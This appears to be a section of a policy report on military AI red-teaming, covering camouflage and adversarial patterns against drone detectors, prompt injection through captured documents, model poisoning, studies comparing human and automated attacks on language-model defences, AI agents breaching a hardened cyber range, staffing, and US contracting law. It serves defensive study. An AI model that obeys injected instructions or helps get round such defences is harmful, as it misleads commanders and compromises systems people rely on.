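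Published lists of real incidents can make the threat seem greater. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed such incidents, most from MITRE's public collection, and gave several reasons to discount them. In some, academics had attacked a real product without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to. In others, the attack would not have achieved a real attacker's goal.

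An enemy who can get into the network has better options than a mathematical attack on the AI. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) judges that an ordinary cyber-attack on the AI part of a system is often more practical. Zhang and colleagues likewise noted that an intruder who could alter sensor data could also launch more destructive attacks.

The war in Ukraine provides only limited evidence about this argument. Both armies use decoys, camouflage nets and radio jamming, but these would be worth using against human observers and unaided sensors even if neither side had any machine learning. Their popularity therefore doesn't show what works best against a model. It does show that an army already has cheap methods of deception, which a designed pattern would have to beat to be worth the trouble.

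There are two good replies to the sceptics. First, criminals want a profit and stop at the cheapest trick that works, whereas a state may spend heavily to protect a few missile launchers, and may have laboratories and a captured drone to practise on. Second, RAND's conclusion is narrower than it sounds, because Zhang and colleagues studied only attempts to hide things. They left decoys for later work, although they recognised that decoys could cause so many false alarms that the people checking them would be overwhelmed.

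RAND's researchers also suggested spending money on detecting attacks. Once a defender notices an attack, they argued, it is often trivial to update the model against that particular example, and the new software can go out within hours. Noticing the attack can take much longer and may depend on luck. They compared this with the radar contest of the Second World War, in which each side gained by recognising quickly that the other had defeated its equipment. By this reasoning, an army should pay for spot checks in the field as well as red-teaming beforehand.

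### Which claims the evidence supports

There is strong evidence that attackers can break models with or without knowledge of the target model, on a computer and outdoors, and by altering training data as well as images. The size of the effect varies greatly with distance and with how many situations a single adversarial pattern has to cover. A commander can therefore safely assume that a model has weaknesses, but cannot apply a failure rate from an academic paper to a particular drone.

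There is almost no public evidence that enemies are now breaking military models. In a 2025 opinion article for The Cipher Brief, a former leader of digital transformation at the CIA insisted that attacks on AI "are not theoretical". But the article's military example, a pattern that makes a drone mistake enemy vehicles for civilian infrastructure, is hypothetical. The author may know of secret cases. Armed forces have good reason to hide their successes and failures here, and a crew that overlooks a vehicle may never learn why, so the lack of public evidence is only weak evidence that no attacks are happening.

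Researchers have hardly tested whether specialists would find what others miss. None of these experiments compared what a specialist team and ordinary testers found in the same system. Supporters can reasonably infer that accuracy tests will miss an attack nobody included in them. Sceptics can reply that if real enemies use nets, decoys and stolen passwords, field testers and cyber teams will find most of the important weaknesses. The National Academies committee also treated attacks on AI as only one kind of realistic threat, alongside the risks of putting the system into an operational environment at all.

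On this evidence, a specialist unit would be most useful where simple tricks and ordinary tests are both likely to fall short, as with small autonomous vehicles that operate near the enemy. The case for such a unit is much weaker for a high-altitude detector used alongside radar and a human analyst.

### Why language models change the calculation

Language models strengthen the case for specialist testing, because attacking with text is much cheaper than attacking with paint. According to the Cipher Brief article, prompt injection is widely recognised as the top risk for applications built on language models. An enemy cannot simply type a question into a model on a classified network, but could inject instructions through the foreign news, intercepted messages or captured documents that intelligence staff bring in.

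A hidden instruction reaches the model exactly as written, whereas a pattern meant to hide a tank from a detector can look different at different altitudes and in different light. Copying the instruction onto another thousand pages takes almost no effort. Vendors also sell closely related models to the public, so an enemy can test thousands of wordings before using one. An army trying to hide a tank from a secret detector can't test its methods this way unless it has captured the detector.

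The attacker also has better odds than with vehicles, because the launcher had to stay hidden every time a sensor looked, while a planted instruction may have to work only once. Suppose an enemy plants instructions in 1,000 documents that analysts will feed to a model. If the model obeys one in a hundred and the analysts catch nine out of ten of the resulting errors, the enemy can still expect one success (1,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 1).

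The threat is more serious for agents, which are language models that can take actions such as searching files, sending messages or updating a database. A model that only writes summaries can mislead the person who reads them, but a hijacked agent could alter a record that many people rely on. How much harm it could do depends mostly on which files and tools its operators let it use.

A closed network gives the defender some protection. An agent that an enemy has tricked into collecting secrets may have no way to send them out, although a false report does harm even if it stays on the network. The enemy also gets little feedback. Someone who attacks a public chatbot sees at once whether it worked, but an enemy who plants a line on a web page may never learn whether an American analyst's model read it. The military version of a model may also have filters that the public one lacks, so an attack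 that worked on the public version could fail.

Poisoning is different because the model would carry the backdoor into every agency that bought it. The gibberish produced in the experiment by Souly and colleagues would do little harm in routine office work, but it could do considerable harm if it appeared across a headquarters in the first hour of an attack.

This means that an enemy has the resources to try attacking a military language model, though it doesn't show that any enemy has done so. It is harder to say the same of attacks that use painted vehicles. Ordinary testers could include hostile text in their trials, and software can generate much of it, but the testers would still need to know which documents an enemy could plausibly write and which mistakes would change a commander's decision.

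### A trial that would settle it

An army could find out how much a specialist red team adds by running a blind trial with real equipment and real crews. Take a reconnaissance drone whose crew has to report vehicles. The testers would fly it over vehicles in four conditions, without telling the crew which was which:

- untouched
- hidden in the ordinary way, with nets, mud or plain panels
- covered with a pattern that specialists designed using only what an enemy could know
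- covered with a pattern that specialists designed with full access to the model

The testers would count the passes on which the crew failed to report the vehicle, whatever the software did. If the specialists' patterns hid no more vehicles than nets and mud, an enemy would have little reason to use them. The difference in results between the two patterns would show how much protection the army gets from keeping its model secret. SABER's published scoring method compares a vehicle under attack with the same vehicle's normal performance, so it cannot by itself show whether simpler methods would have worked as well.

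The trial would have to be larger than the academic ones. Shrestha and colleagues estimate that distinguishing a 12% success rate from zero would take on the order of 100 pairs of images. Comparing two kinds of concealment requires a larger sample. If crews miss 10% of vehicles under nets and 20% under a designed pattern, the testers need about 200 independent passes in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and each pass counts only once, however many frames it produces.

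To compare the teams, the army would give the same drone to its ordinary testers and to a specialist team, with equal time and money, and keep the teams apart. It would do the same with a language model that summarises foreign documents. An independent group would then try to reproduce every reported weakness with the usual operators at work, and discard any that did not affect the mission. The army would repeat the comparison on enough systems to rule out luck. The number of remaining weaknesses that only the specialists had found would measure what the army gets for the cost of the unit.

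## Operators or technical specialists: who finds the weaknesses

DeHenre wanted operators on her team from the start, even before they had technical skills, to judge what other people's attacks could do to an operation. Some operators with no technical training have found weaknesses themselves, and software can now do part of the specialists' work. The right mix of people is therefore less obvious than it was in 2021.

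### What each group can do

In the assessment of a reconnaissance drone described earlier, the two groups would contribute different things at each step.

| Step | Operators | Technical specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Know which parts of the mission depend on the detector | Know which parts of the software an attacker could reach |
| Threat model | Know how enemy troops hide and what materials they carry | Know which attacks the enemy's skills and computers allow |
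| Access | Know what an enemy could watch or capture in the field | Use the model's weights, or build a copy without them |
| Attack | Try nets, decoys and odd movements | Design patterns, poison data and break into networks |
| Mission effect | Judge whether the crew would notice and recover | Design the trial and work out whether chance explains the result |
| Report | Explain the danger to commanders | Give engineers enough detail to reproduce the failure |
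| Fix | Say whether a crew could live with the repair in combat | Retrain the model or add a monitor |
| Retest | Change tactics as an enemy would | Attack the new defence, knowing how it works |

Operators contribute most when the team chooses what to attack and judges whether a successful attack matters. Technical specialists do most of the work between those steps, and nearly all the repairs. DeHenre's claim about operators is therefore correct but incomplete, because a team of operators alone could tell a program office that its detector had failed but could explain little about why.

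### Marines against a robot

The best-known case of operators beating a military model comes from *Four Battlegrounds*, a book by Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon policy analyst and Army veteran. DARPA's Squad X programme was developing technology to help a squad keep track of its surroundings, and its engineers spent six days training a robot with a team of Marines. According to Business Insider, the Marines then invented a game in which the robot sat in the middle of a roundabout and eight of them tried to touch it without being detected.

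Marines needed only a day to work out that they could evade an AI detector by not looking human, according to *Marines Outwitted an AI Security Camera by Hiding in a Cardboard Box* (Hauptman, 2023). HotHardware's *Marines Fooled A DARPA Robot With A Hilarious Metal Gear Solid Trick*, which quotes a book that recounts the test, describes a detector trained to recognise people walking. Two Marines somersaulted for 300 metres, two more moved under a cardboard box, and another stripped a fir tree and walked behind its branches.

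Nobody computed a gradient to find this weakness. A specialist given the same task might well have started with patterned clothing, because the research literature focuses on it, and might never have thought of the box. The story also fits the sceptics' view that real attackers will use whatever simple method works.

But the Marines had spent six days helping to train the robot, so they had a good idea of what it had seen. An enemy might have to learn that by trial and error, under fire. The story also comes from one man's recollection and doesn't include a count of failed attempts, and no specialists tried the same game for comparison. The engineers could add pictures of moving boxes to the training data, but the next squad could hide under a tarpaulin instead. To fix the underlying problem, someone has to understand why a detector trained on people walking misses people who approach in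 other ways.

### Two hundred clinicians and three chatbots

The Pentagon used a much larger group of operators to test medical chatbots, and announced the results in January 2025. Humane Intelligence, a technology non-profit, ran the test with the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. More than 200 people took part, including clinicians and health analysts from the department, according to Nextgov's *DOD announces completion of pilot to identify medical AI vulnerabilities* (2025). They compared how three popular language models summarised clinical notes and gave medical advice.

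DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the military’s healthcare’* (2025) reports that the participants were volunteers. The organisers masked the models' identities to prevent bias, and asked for realistic conversations based on fictional cases to protect patients' privacy. The volunteers produced more than 800 findings of possible vulnerabilities and biases, or about four each. A spokesperson said the findings included demographic biases that could affect military health care, but gave few other details. The office planned to turn the results into benchmark data for judging future products, and to write a playbook for similar tests elsewhere in the department.

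The figure of 800 is hard to interpret. The department called the vulnerabilities "potential" and did not say how many were duplicates or how many could have hurt a patient. It also did not say how many conversations the volunteers held, so outsiders cannot calculate a failure rate. In November 2025, *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* still described the study as unpublished.

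The instructions also made the exercise closer to ordinary testing than to red-teaming in the military sense. A clinician who asks a model for advice about a fictional patient will notice if the advice is bad, but she is unlikely to discover that an enemy could hide an instruction in the patient's notes, because nobody asked her to imagine an enemy. OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*, which reprints the department's announcement, mentions an earlier exercise in spring 2024 that paid bounties. Bounties might attract more determined attackers, but those attackers would still need to know how a hospital ward works.

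*Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* (Chang, Farah and colleagues, 2025) describes a civilian experiment that put 80 people into mixed teams of clinicians, medical and engineering students, and technical professionals. The teams wrote 376 prompts for several versions of ChatGPT. Six medically trained reviewers judged 20.1% of the 1,504 responses inappropriate, and about half of those contained factual errors.

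Some of the failures took medical knowledge to spot. When a user asked one model for an account of a patient's present illness, it also invented details about the patient's home life. It gave a white patient a supportive family, and a Black patient a divorce and strained relations with relatives. The reviewer noted the racial bias and also that social history didn't belong in the answer. An engineer might have missed both problems because the note was fluent.

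The models in this experiment are old now, but one result still matters for staffing. About a fifth of the prompts got an acceptable answer from GPT-3.5 and an inappropriate one from a newer version. If a military hospital borrows clinicians for one test and then upgrades its chatbot, it will have to borrow them again. The experiment can't show whether the clinicians or the engineers mattered more, because Chang and colleagues did not run teams of only one or the other.

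### Human attackers and automated ones

Most of the evidence about specialists comes from attacks on language models, where researchers can compare people with software because both attack by sending text. The strongest study is *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its maker's rules).

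The researchers' automated attacks ran in a loop in which software proposed an attack, scored the result and revised the more promising attempts. The researchers chose and tuned a method for each defence, and most of the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time, although most of the defences' inventors had reported rates near zero. Two defences against prompt injection let through as few as 1% of a fixed set of stored attacks, but an adaptive search beat both more than 95% of the time.

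Human attackers also did well in an online contest held by Nasr and colleagues, where more than 500 participants found 265 successful attacks on one of those two defences and 178 on the other. They succeeded in every scenario in the comparison, while the stored attacks succeeded in none. This shows that an army that replayed old attacks against each new version of a model could easily mistake a weak defence for a strong one. The contest figures are counts rather than rates, so they don't show whether a person or a program finds more weaknesses in an hour.

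*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 language-model challenges. Users solved the challenge 69.5% of the time when they used some automation, compared with 47.6% when they typed everything by hand. The success rate was 76.9% when they relied entirely on automation and 63.1% when they mixed the two methods. However, users automated their attacks in only about 5% of cases.

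Automated attacks have the advantage partly because they can make more attempts in the same time. On the hardest challenge, 0.03% of attempts succeeded. If every attempt had the same independent chance, an attacker would need about 2,300 tries for an even chance of success. That would take 38 hours for someone typing one prompt a minute and about one hour for a program sending 40 a minute. People learn from their failures, so the true gap is smaller. On some challenges that called for creative reasoning, the manual attackers who succeeded were about five times faster than the automated ones.

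The paper may overstate the gap. Employees of the company that runs the platform wrote it, and their method of sorting users favours automation. Their first rule counted sessions of ten requests or fewer as manual and those of more than 1,000 as automated, so people who gave up early lowered the manual score. People who can write attack software also probably know more about language models than the average user. Mixed methods may have scored low for a similar reason, if people turned to software only after failing a hard challenge by hand.

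In both studies, "automated" attacks depended on people with technical skill, so the comparison is between specialists with good tools and people without them. A specialist has to choose the method, write the scoring rule and notice when the software is exploiting a mistake in the score. Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand to catch such mistakes.

Technical skill also comes in several kinds. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes an attack on ChatGPT Agent by a team from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which included experts in ordinary cybersecurity and experts in attacking AI agents. The team first thought the software flaws it had found were useless, but then combined them with an attack on the model, and the final attack worked about half the time. The example also shows that a government office can employ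 people who can do this work, although OpenAI had given them early access.

### Whether AI can replace the specialists

If a program can attack a model with little human help, a military team might need fewer specialists. Two results from computer security offer conflicting evidence on this.

Hack The Box, a company that sells security training, held a 72-hour competition called NeuroGrid in November 2025. *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, the analysis it published the following March, compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 human teams that did not, on 36 challenges. Averaged over the challenges, the AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times that of the human teams. The ratio fell to 2.84 among the top quarter of teams, 2.3 among the top tenth and 1.69 among the top 5%. The best human team solved all 36 challenges, while the best AI team solved 32. Three of the hardest challenges were not solved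 by any AI team.

People supervised the AI teams, so NeuroGrid measured what AI adds to human effort. The company's averaging method also somewhat overstates AI's advantage. If 1% of human teams and 8% of AI teams solve a challenge, that challenge adds a ratio of eight to the average, even though few teams solved it. Still, the shrinking advantage suggests that AI expands what an expert can solve less than what a beginner can. She gains more in speed, since the best AI teams finished challenges about four times faster than the best human teams. Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* reports that AI agents had accounts on 17 of the top 25 teams at the company's 2026 championship, but this may mean only that strong teams adopt new tools early.

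The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested AI models without human help. In late 2026 it reported results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it had spent five months building with no deliberate way in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical successful run by the newest model took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*. AISI's chief executive said the institute had thought the network would hold "for a lot longer", as Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports.

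AISI cautioned that it had switched off the models' safeguards and that a configuration error initially gave them more access than intended. It added that the network ran automatic protection but had no people watching for intruders, lacked one important Windows defence and was much smaller and tidier than a real company's. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. Irregular's separate evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, so testers evidently mean different things by "hardened".

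Zero Energy is a more recent and more direct test of AI working alone than NeuroGrid, and it makes any staffing plan that relies on humans being better than AI at hard technical problems look risky. But both results concern computer networks, so for military AI they apply most directly to the computers around a model. An agent that can take over a company's research network might also get into a database of training images.

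They probably carry over well to prompt injection, because an agent can try thousands of wordings with little effort and see at once which ones work. In AI security, one of NeuroGrid's nine subjects, the AI teams' solve rate was between four and five times the human rate, one of their largest advantages. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* describes a similar use of AI agents in medicine. Each agent starts with a plausible health question and keeps changing it in response to the model's answers, until the model breaks a rule or the agent runs out of tries. Physicians helped to review the failures and judge the medically important ones, according to a 2025 version of the paper.

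The results carry over poorly to painted vehicles. Each attempt needs a printer, a lorry and a flight, so an agent can learn from thousands of failures only in simulation, and simulated patterns often lose much of their effect outdoors. AISI's models also had a clear goal, to recover one administrator's password data. A program can't check as easily whether a tired drone crew would have noticed a missing launcher.

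Cheap AI attackers would therefore increase the demand for operators, because more findings without more analysts would mostly mean a longer queue. If agents found 300 possible weaknesses in an intelligence assistant overnight, an analyst might need three hours to decide whether each one would mislead a headquarters. Reviewing them all would take one person 900 hours, or more than 22 working weeks.

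A military team would also need suitable models. The public versions of Astra have guardrails against cyber-attacks, so the vendor would have to supply a less restricted one. Or the team could run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own secret network. Haigh expects open models to reach comparable skill during 2027, and enemies will be able to download them too.

In the long run, automation may reduce the supply of experts. Beginners learn on routine problems, which AI now solves best, and Hack The Box warns of a "missing middle" of people who never get enough practice to become senior. The company sells such practice, so it has a commercial interest in the warning, but the academic paper *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) raises a similar worry and argues that automation should help people develop their skills. An armed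 force could have its recruits attack a model by hand before they see what AI agents found. This would take longer, and a commander with a deadline would be tempted to skip it.

### Keeping people who can do the work

DeHenre had no office to join after her fellowship, and a force that trains people without creating jobs for them wastes much of the training. *The DOD's Hidden Artificial Intelligence Workforce* (Gehlhaus, Hodge and colleagues, 2021) argues more generally that the department needs both a steady supply of expertise and opportunities for people to use it.

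Even when the job exists, officers usually leave it after a few years. Suppose a posting lasts three years and an officer needs 18 months to become good at attacking models. She is fully useful for half the posting, so the team needs 12 officers to have six capable ones at any time. If postings lasted six years, it would need eight. The Army's new AI specialty for officers could help, because officers who stay in the field can carry their skills from one posting to the next. It will help less if promotion boards prefer officers who build AI systems to those who attack them.

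Operators suffer less from rotation than specialists do, and may benefit from it. A drone pilot who spends six years in a test unit forgets how crews work under pressure, and the enemy's methods change in the meantime. A sensible team would therefore keep its specialists for a long time and replace its operators often, rather than apply one rule to the whole unit.

Pay is a harder problem for specialists in uniform. Military pay depends mostly on rank and length of service, so a captain who can break a language model earns much the same as one who can't, even though AI companies can offer her more. Bonuses narrow the gap. The work also gives her a reason to stay, since few private employers can let her attack a real weapon using secret intelligence about the enemy it would face. Civilian posts at least avoid the regular moves between jobs that uniformed staff face.

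Armed forces can bring in specialists through direct commissions, which appoint civilian experts as officers, sometimes at a fairly senior rank, without the usual years of junior service. This quickly solves the training problem but not the pay problem. The new officers also have no experience of the missions, so the team still needs operators.

Reservists keep their civilian salaries, and their skills stay current because they use those skills every week. But they have little time to give. A reservist who serves one weekend a month and two weeks a year works about 38 days, so ten reservists provide 380 days a year, less than two full-time people working 220 days each. The ten are also seldom all present when a test range becomes free. They suit short, planned attacks on language models better than nine months of work on a vehicle.

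DeHenre's comparison with the Air Force Weapons School works for prestige but less well for training, because aircrew arrive at the school already expert in their aircraft, whereas her operators would arrive as beginners in machine learning. Pilots in the aggressor squadrons, who play the enemy in air combat training, also know both how to fly and what the opponent would do. In an AI red team, different people usually have the technical skill and the knowledge of the opponent, so the squadrons are a better model for studying an enemy than for choosing staff.

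Teaching operators more about AI is a cheaper way to narrow the gap. An article in War on the Rocks argues that troops, particularly in special operations, need a deeper understanding of AI because the department can't rely on technical experts alone. An operator who understands roughly how a detector learns could work out why the cardboard box worked and think of similar tricks. She would still need a specialist to design a pattern or search a model for a backdoor.

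### A team of ten

A team of five operators and five specialists, a mix similar to SABER's, might have to attack both a reconnaissance drone's detector and a language model that summarises captured documents.

The operators are a leader who has commanded a drone unit, a drone sensor operator, an intelligence analyst who uses the language model, an electronic-warfare operator, and an officer who studies how a particular enemy deceives its opponents. The specialists are an expert in image models, an expert in language models, a specialist in breaking into networks, a security engineer who works on the drone's onboard computer, and a machine-learning engineer who builds the attack software and analyses the results.

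| Attack | With no operators | With no specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Troops approach under boxes or in odd postures | The team may never think of it | The team finds it |
| Cheap decoys flood the crew with alarms | The team counts the alarms but can't tell when the crew would stop checking them | The team finds it |
| A designed pattern on vehicle roofs | The team finds it, but may test it on vehicles or flights that don't matter | The team misses it and tries only nets and ordinary paint |
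| Hidden instructions in captured documents | The team may use a kind of document that analysts never load | The team finds crude wordings and misses those that get past a filter |
| Intrusion into the store of training images | The team finds it | The team misses it |
| A backdoor in a purchased model | The team has a small chance of finding it | The team has almost no chance |

A red team without technical specialists cannot carry out some kinds of attack at all. If it lacks operators instead, it can still carry out most attacks, but it wastes effort on ones that no enemy would use or no crew would fall for, and it misses simple tricks that an enemy would probably try first. Which gap is worse depends on the system. For a detector that works alongside experienced crews, the army might learn more from five Marines spending a day at a roundabout trying to fool it than from specialists. For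 a language model that reads whatever the enemy writes, lacking specialists would be worse.

If money ran short, the team could give up a specialist more safely than it could have in 2021, because AI agents can now do much of the network intruder's searching and run many of the language-model expert's trials. Someone would still have to direct the agents and recognise when a result only looks like a success. Operators are easier to borrow than specialists. A squadron can lend a sensor operator for a month, and she'll arrive with fresher knowledge than a permanent member has. A specialist who leaves after a month, however, takes most of what she has learned about the target with her. The natural permanent core is therefore a few specialists and an experienced military leader, with other operators joining temporarily. DeHenre expected to start the other way round, with operators as the core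 and technical specialists on contract.

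## Which work contractors may do and which must stay in government

The technical specialists on a red team could be soldiers, civil servants or contractors. DeHenre objected to outsourcing parts of warfare but left open whether red-teaming was one of them. American law reserves most of the decisions surrounding a red-team attack for government employees, but it lets companies do most of the attacking. Anyone who wants government employees to do the attacking therefore has to argue for it on practical grounds.

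### The legal test

US law and policy reserve for government employees any "inherently governmental function", meaning work closely related to the public interest. In 2011 the Office of Federal Procurement Policy, part of the White House budget office, issued a policy letter with two tests for identifying such work. A function qualifies by its nature if the person performing it uses the government's sovereign powers, as a judge or a military commander does. It can also qualify because of the discretion it involves. A government employee must make any decision that commits the government to one course of action when it could have taken another, unless existing rules already limit the choice and officials review it.

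The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for government purchasing, forbids agencies to contract out inherently governmental functions. Its current wording, in the *FAR Overhaul*, gives 20 examples. Several could apply to a red team: commanding military forces, determining agency policy, directing federal employees, controlling intelligence operations, and accepting or rejecting a contractor's products. Neither testing nor red-teaming is on the list, but the list is not exhaustive, so their absence doesn't mean that contractors may do them.

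Another list covers work that companies may usually do, but that can become work that must stay in government depending on how the company or the government handles it. The list includes evaluating another contractor's performance, inspection services, and analyses that officials use to make policy. If the Army hired one company to attack another company's model before buying the model, that work would probably fall under this list.

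The current wording comes from a government-wide rewrite of the rulebook. The Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 7* (2026) has required the department's contracting officers to use it since 1 February 2026. The older text, the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 7.5* (2026), has the same 20 examples in slightly different words. The law firm Hogan Lovells describes the new versions as interim measures until formal rulemaking. Redstone GCI's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Changes Are Out for Public Comments* (2026) reports that officials proposed the first four permanent rules on 23 June.

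Before the department signs a contract for services, an official must state in writing that none of the work is inherently governmental. The department also requires the official to follow DoD Instruction 1100.22, its instruction on workforce mix, and to confirm that the instruction does not exempt the work from private-sector performance. The instruction allows exemptions for reasons outside the two legal tests, such as when a job needs knowledge that only military service provides, or when service members need the post to develop their careers. DeHenre could have made a stronger argument from this instruction than from her general remark about warfare. The department could reserve some red-team posts for service members on either ground, but Congress does not require it to.

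### When a company may not test its own product

Congress limits the role a system's maker may play in testing it. Under 10 U.S.C. 4171, a major weapons program must complete operational testing before it goes beyond low-rate initial production, and the maker's employees may not help conduct that testing. They may operate or maintain the system during the test if the Defense Department plans for them to do the same job in combat.

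A company that helped develop or produce the system also may not help set the criteria for collecting data or judging performance. This limit does not apply to a company that has only tested the system for the government. An independent red-team company could therefore attack the same drone year after year, but the drone's maker could not run the attacks in the operational test. The statute guards against a maker's bias and does not require testers to be government employees.

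It also leaves much military AI uncovered. A chatbot subscription may not count as a major weapons program, and a vendor can run unlimited tests of its own during development. For many of the language models that armed forces now buy, the testers' impartiality depends on the department's contract terms.

### Six tasks in one assessment

The table applies these rules to the main tasks in a red-team assessment. Only the entry on ordering a fix comes almost directly from the regulation's list. The others are inferences, mostly from the discretion test in the 2011 letter.

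| Task | Who may do it | What a contractor may contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to test | Government, because the choice sets priorities for the force | A ranked list of suggestions |
| Authorising an attack | Government, because a commander accepts the risk to a working system | A draft plan and safety rules |
| Building the tools | Anyone | All of it |
| Carrying out the attack | Usually anyone, within limits that an official has approved | Most of it, except that a maker may not conduct the operational test of its own major system |
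| Judging whether the risk is acceptable | Government | Failure rates and an explanation of what they mean |
| Ordering a fix | Government | A recommended repair, and the repair itself if the contractor built the system |

If a red team finds that a pattern on a lorry's roof defeats a drone's detector, somebody has to tell the vendor to retrain the model, or refuse to accept the drone until the vendor does. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, only officials may order changes in contract performance or reject products. A contractor also can't give orders to the federal employees in the program office. If the "authorities" DeHenre wanted included the power to demand repairs, government employees would have to hold that power.

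Carrying out an attack is harder to classify, because it depends on how much the attacker decides along the way. A contractor who runs an approved set of attacks on a copy of a model in a laboratory commits the government to nothing. But if she is inside a live command network and finds an unexpected route into a system that controls weapons, someone has to decide whether to continue. If her instructions are to stop and call an officer, the officer decides. If the contract leaves the choice to her, the department may have outsourced a decision it should have kept, even though her technical work is the same.

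DeHenre's remark about warfare would apply most clearly to a red team that used its methods against an enemy. The National Academies committee wanted the Air Force's red teams to help develop attacks on enemy AI, and the 2011 letter lists combat as an example of inherently governmental work. A company could build the software for such an attack, but the department could not hire it to fight. Testing the department's own detector is not combat, even when the pattern on the lorry is the same one the team would use against an enemy.

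### How officials can lose control without breaking the rules

An official can make every decision reserved for government and still control very little. Suppose a contractor reports that a detector's risk is low, and the official who must accept or reject that risk has no one on her staff who can read the analysis. If she signs, the contractor has effectively made a decision that is legally hers.

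The regulation partly addresses this. An official who certifies that a contract contains no inherently governmental work is supposed to consider how far the contract would restrict the discretion and accountability of the officials who use the results. The 2011 letter also required agencies to keep enough of their own people in "critical functions", meaning work an agency needs to control its mission, even where companies do the rest. Knowing whether weapons will fail under attack seems critical in this sense, and if it is, the department needs some AI specialists of its own, though the letter doesn't set a number.

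Stricter conditions apply when a company does acquisition work that is close to inherently governmental, such as evaluating another contractor's product. Under the Department of War's deviation, a contracting officer must first determine that the department can't reasonably make its own people available for the work, and that department employees will oversee the contractor and do the inherently governmental part themselves. The officer must also make sure that the department addresses any conflict of interest. The law therefore treats contractors as a fallback for this kind of work. Since the department is short of specialists, the availability condition may be easy to meet for years.

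DeHenre's plan to start with contractors and hire staff later also fits the rules better than the opposite order. A government-wide moratorium bars agencies from contracting out work that civilian employees do or that an agency has designated for them. If the department built a civilian red team and then found it too expensive, it could not simply hire a company to take over the work.

### Conflicts of interest, secrets and lost knowledge

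Procurement lawyers usually divide a contractor's conflicts of interest into three kinds, and a company that both sells AI and tests it could have all of them. The company would learn confidential details from attacking a rival's model, which could help its own bids. It might write the test standard to suit its own products. It might have to judge a system it had built or advised on. The department could avoid most of this by hiring only companies with no AI to sell, but that would exclude the laboratories that employ many of the best attackers.

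Secrecy is a weaker reason to employ the attackers directly. Contractors can hold clearances, so it matters more who keeps the findings and what the attackers do next. A flaw in the Army's version of a commercial language model probably exists in the civilian version too, and a company that found it could build a product that protects against it and sell that to banks. The contract can forbid this, but the department can't easily tell whether an engineer is using what she remembers when she designs her next product. Government staff pose the same risk, since a captain who leaves for an AI company remembers just as much. The department would protect the findings better by keeping them all on its own networks than by employing the attackers itself.

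The department also loses knowledge when a contract ends. A final report normally describes the attacks that worked and leaves out most of those that didn't. Suppose a team tries 40 ideas, each taking three days, and four succeed. A new contractor who receives only the report could spend 108 days repeating the 36 failures. The department can avoid this by requiring each contractor to hand over its attack code and a record of every attempt.

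The department's purchasing guidance also has a training rule for contracts in a crisis abroad. If a commander's plan requires military members to replace contractors, planners must consider making the contractor train them. A red-team contract could include the same training requirement in peacetime, so that service members would work beside the company's red-teamers and take over some of their work when the contract ended. This would be a practical way to make DeHenre's transition from hired specialists to government ones.

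The same guidance covers work that becomes inherently governmental once a crisis begins. The contract has to state which event will end the contractor's role, and should require a plan for resuming the work afterwards. A company might red-team a headquarters' software every month in peacetime, then have to withdraw when the headquarters started directing a war. Without trained service members to take over, the testing would stop just as enemy attacks on the software became more likely.

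### Anthropic and the loss of access to a model

To examine a commercial model closely, a red team needs either the seller's cooperation or a contract that makes that cooperation unnecessary. The 2026 dispute between the department and Anthropic showed how badly a relationship with a seller can go wrong. The department began using Claude in 2024 in connection with military operations, according to the court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

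Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about who should limit the use of Anthropic's model. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Anthropic insisted on contract terms to keep its technology out of lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon demanded the freedom to use any generative AI it bought for any purpose its leaders deemed lawful.

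On 27 February and 3 March, President Trump and Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that they also ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products permanently and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it. The government relied on two statutes. One covers the risk that an adversary will compromise a national security system. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers the risk that "any person" will sabotage or manipulate a product, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court.

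Anthropic argued that the government's actions were illegal and violated its constitutional rights to free speech and due process. In August the California court ruled for the company on the statute about adversaries. It found that the designation was invalid and an unconstitutional attempt to retaliate against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The judge called the record the government submitted to justify its actions "slim".

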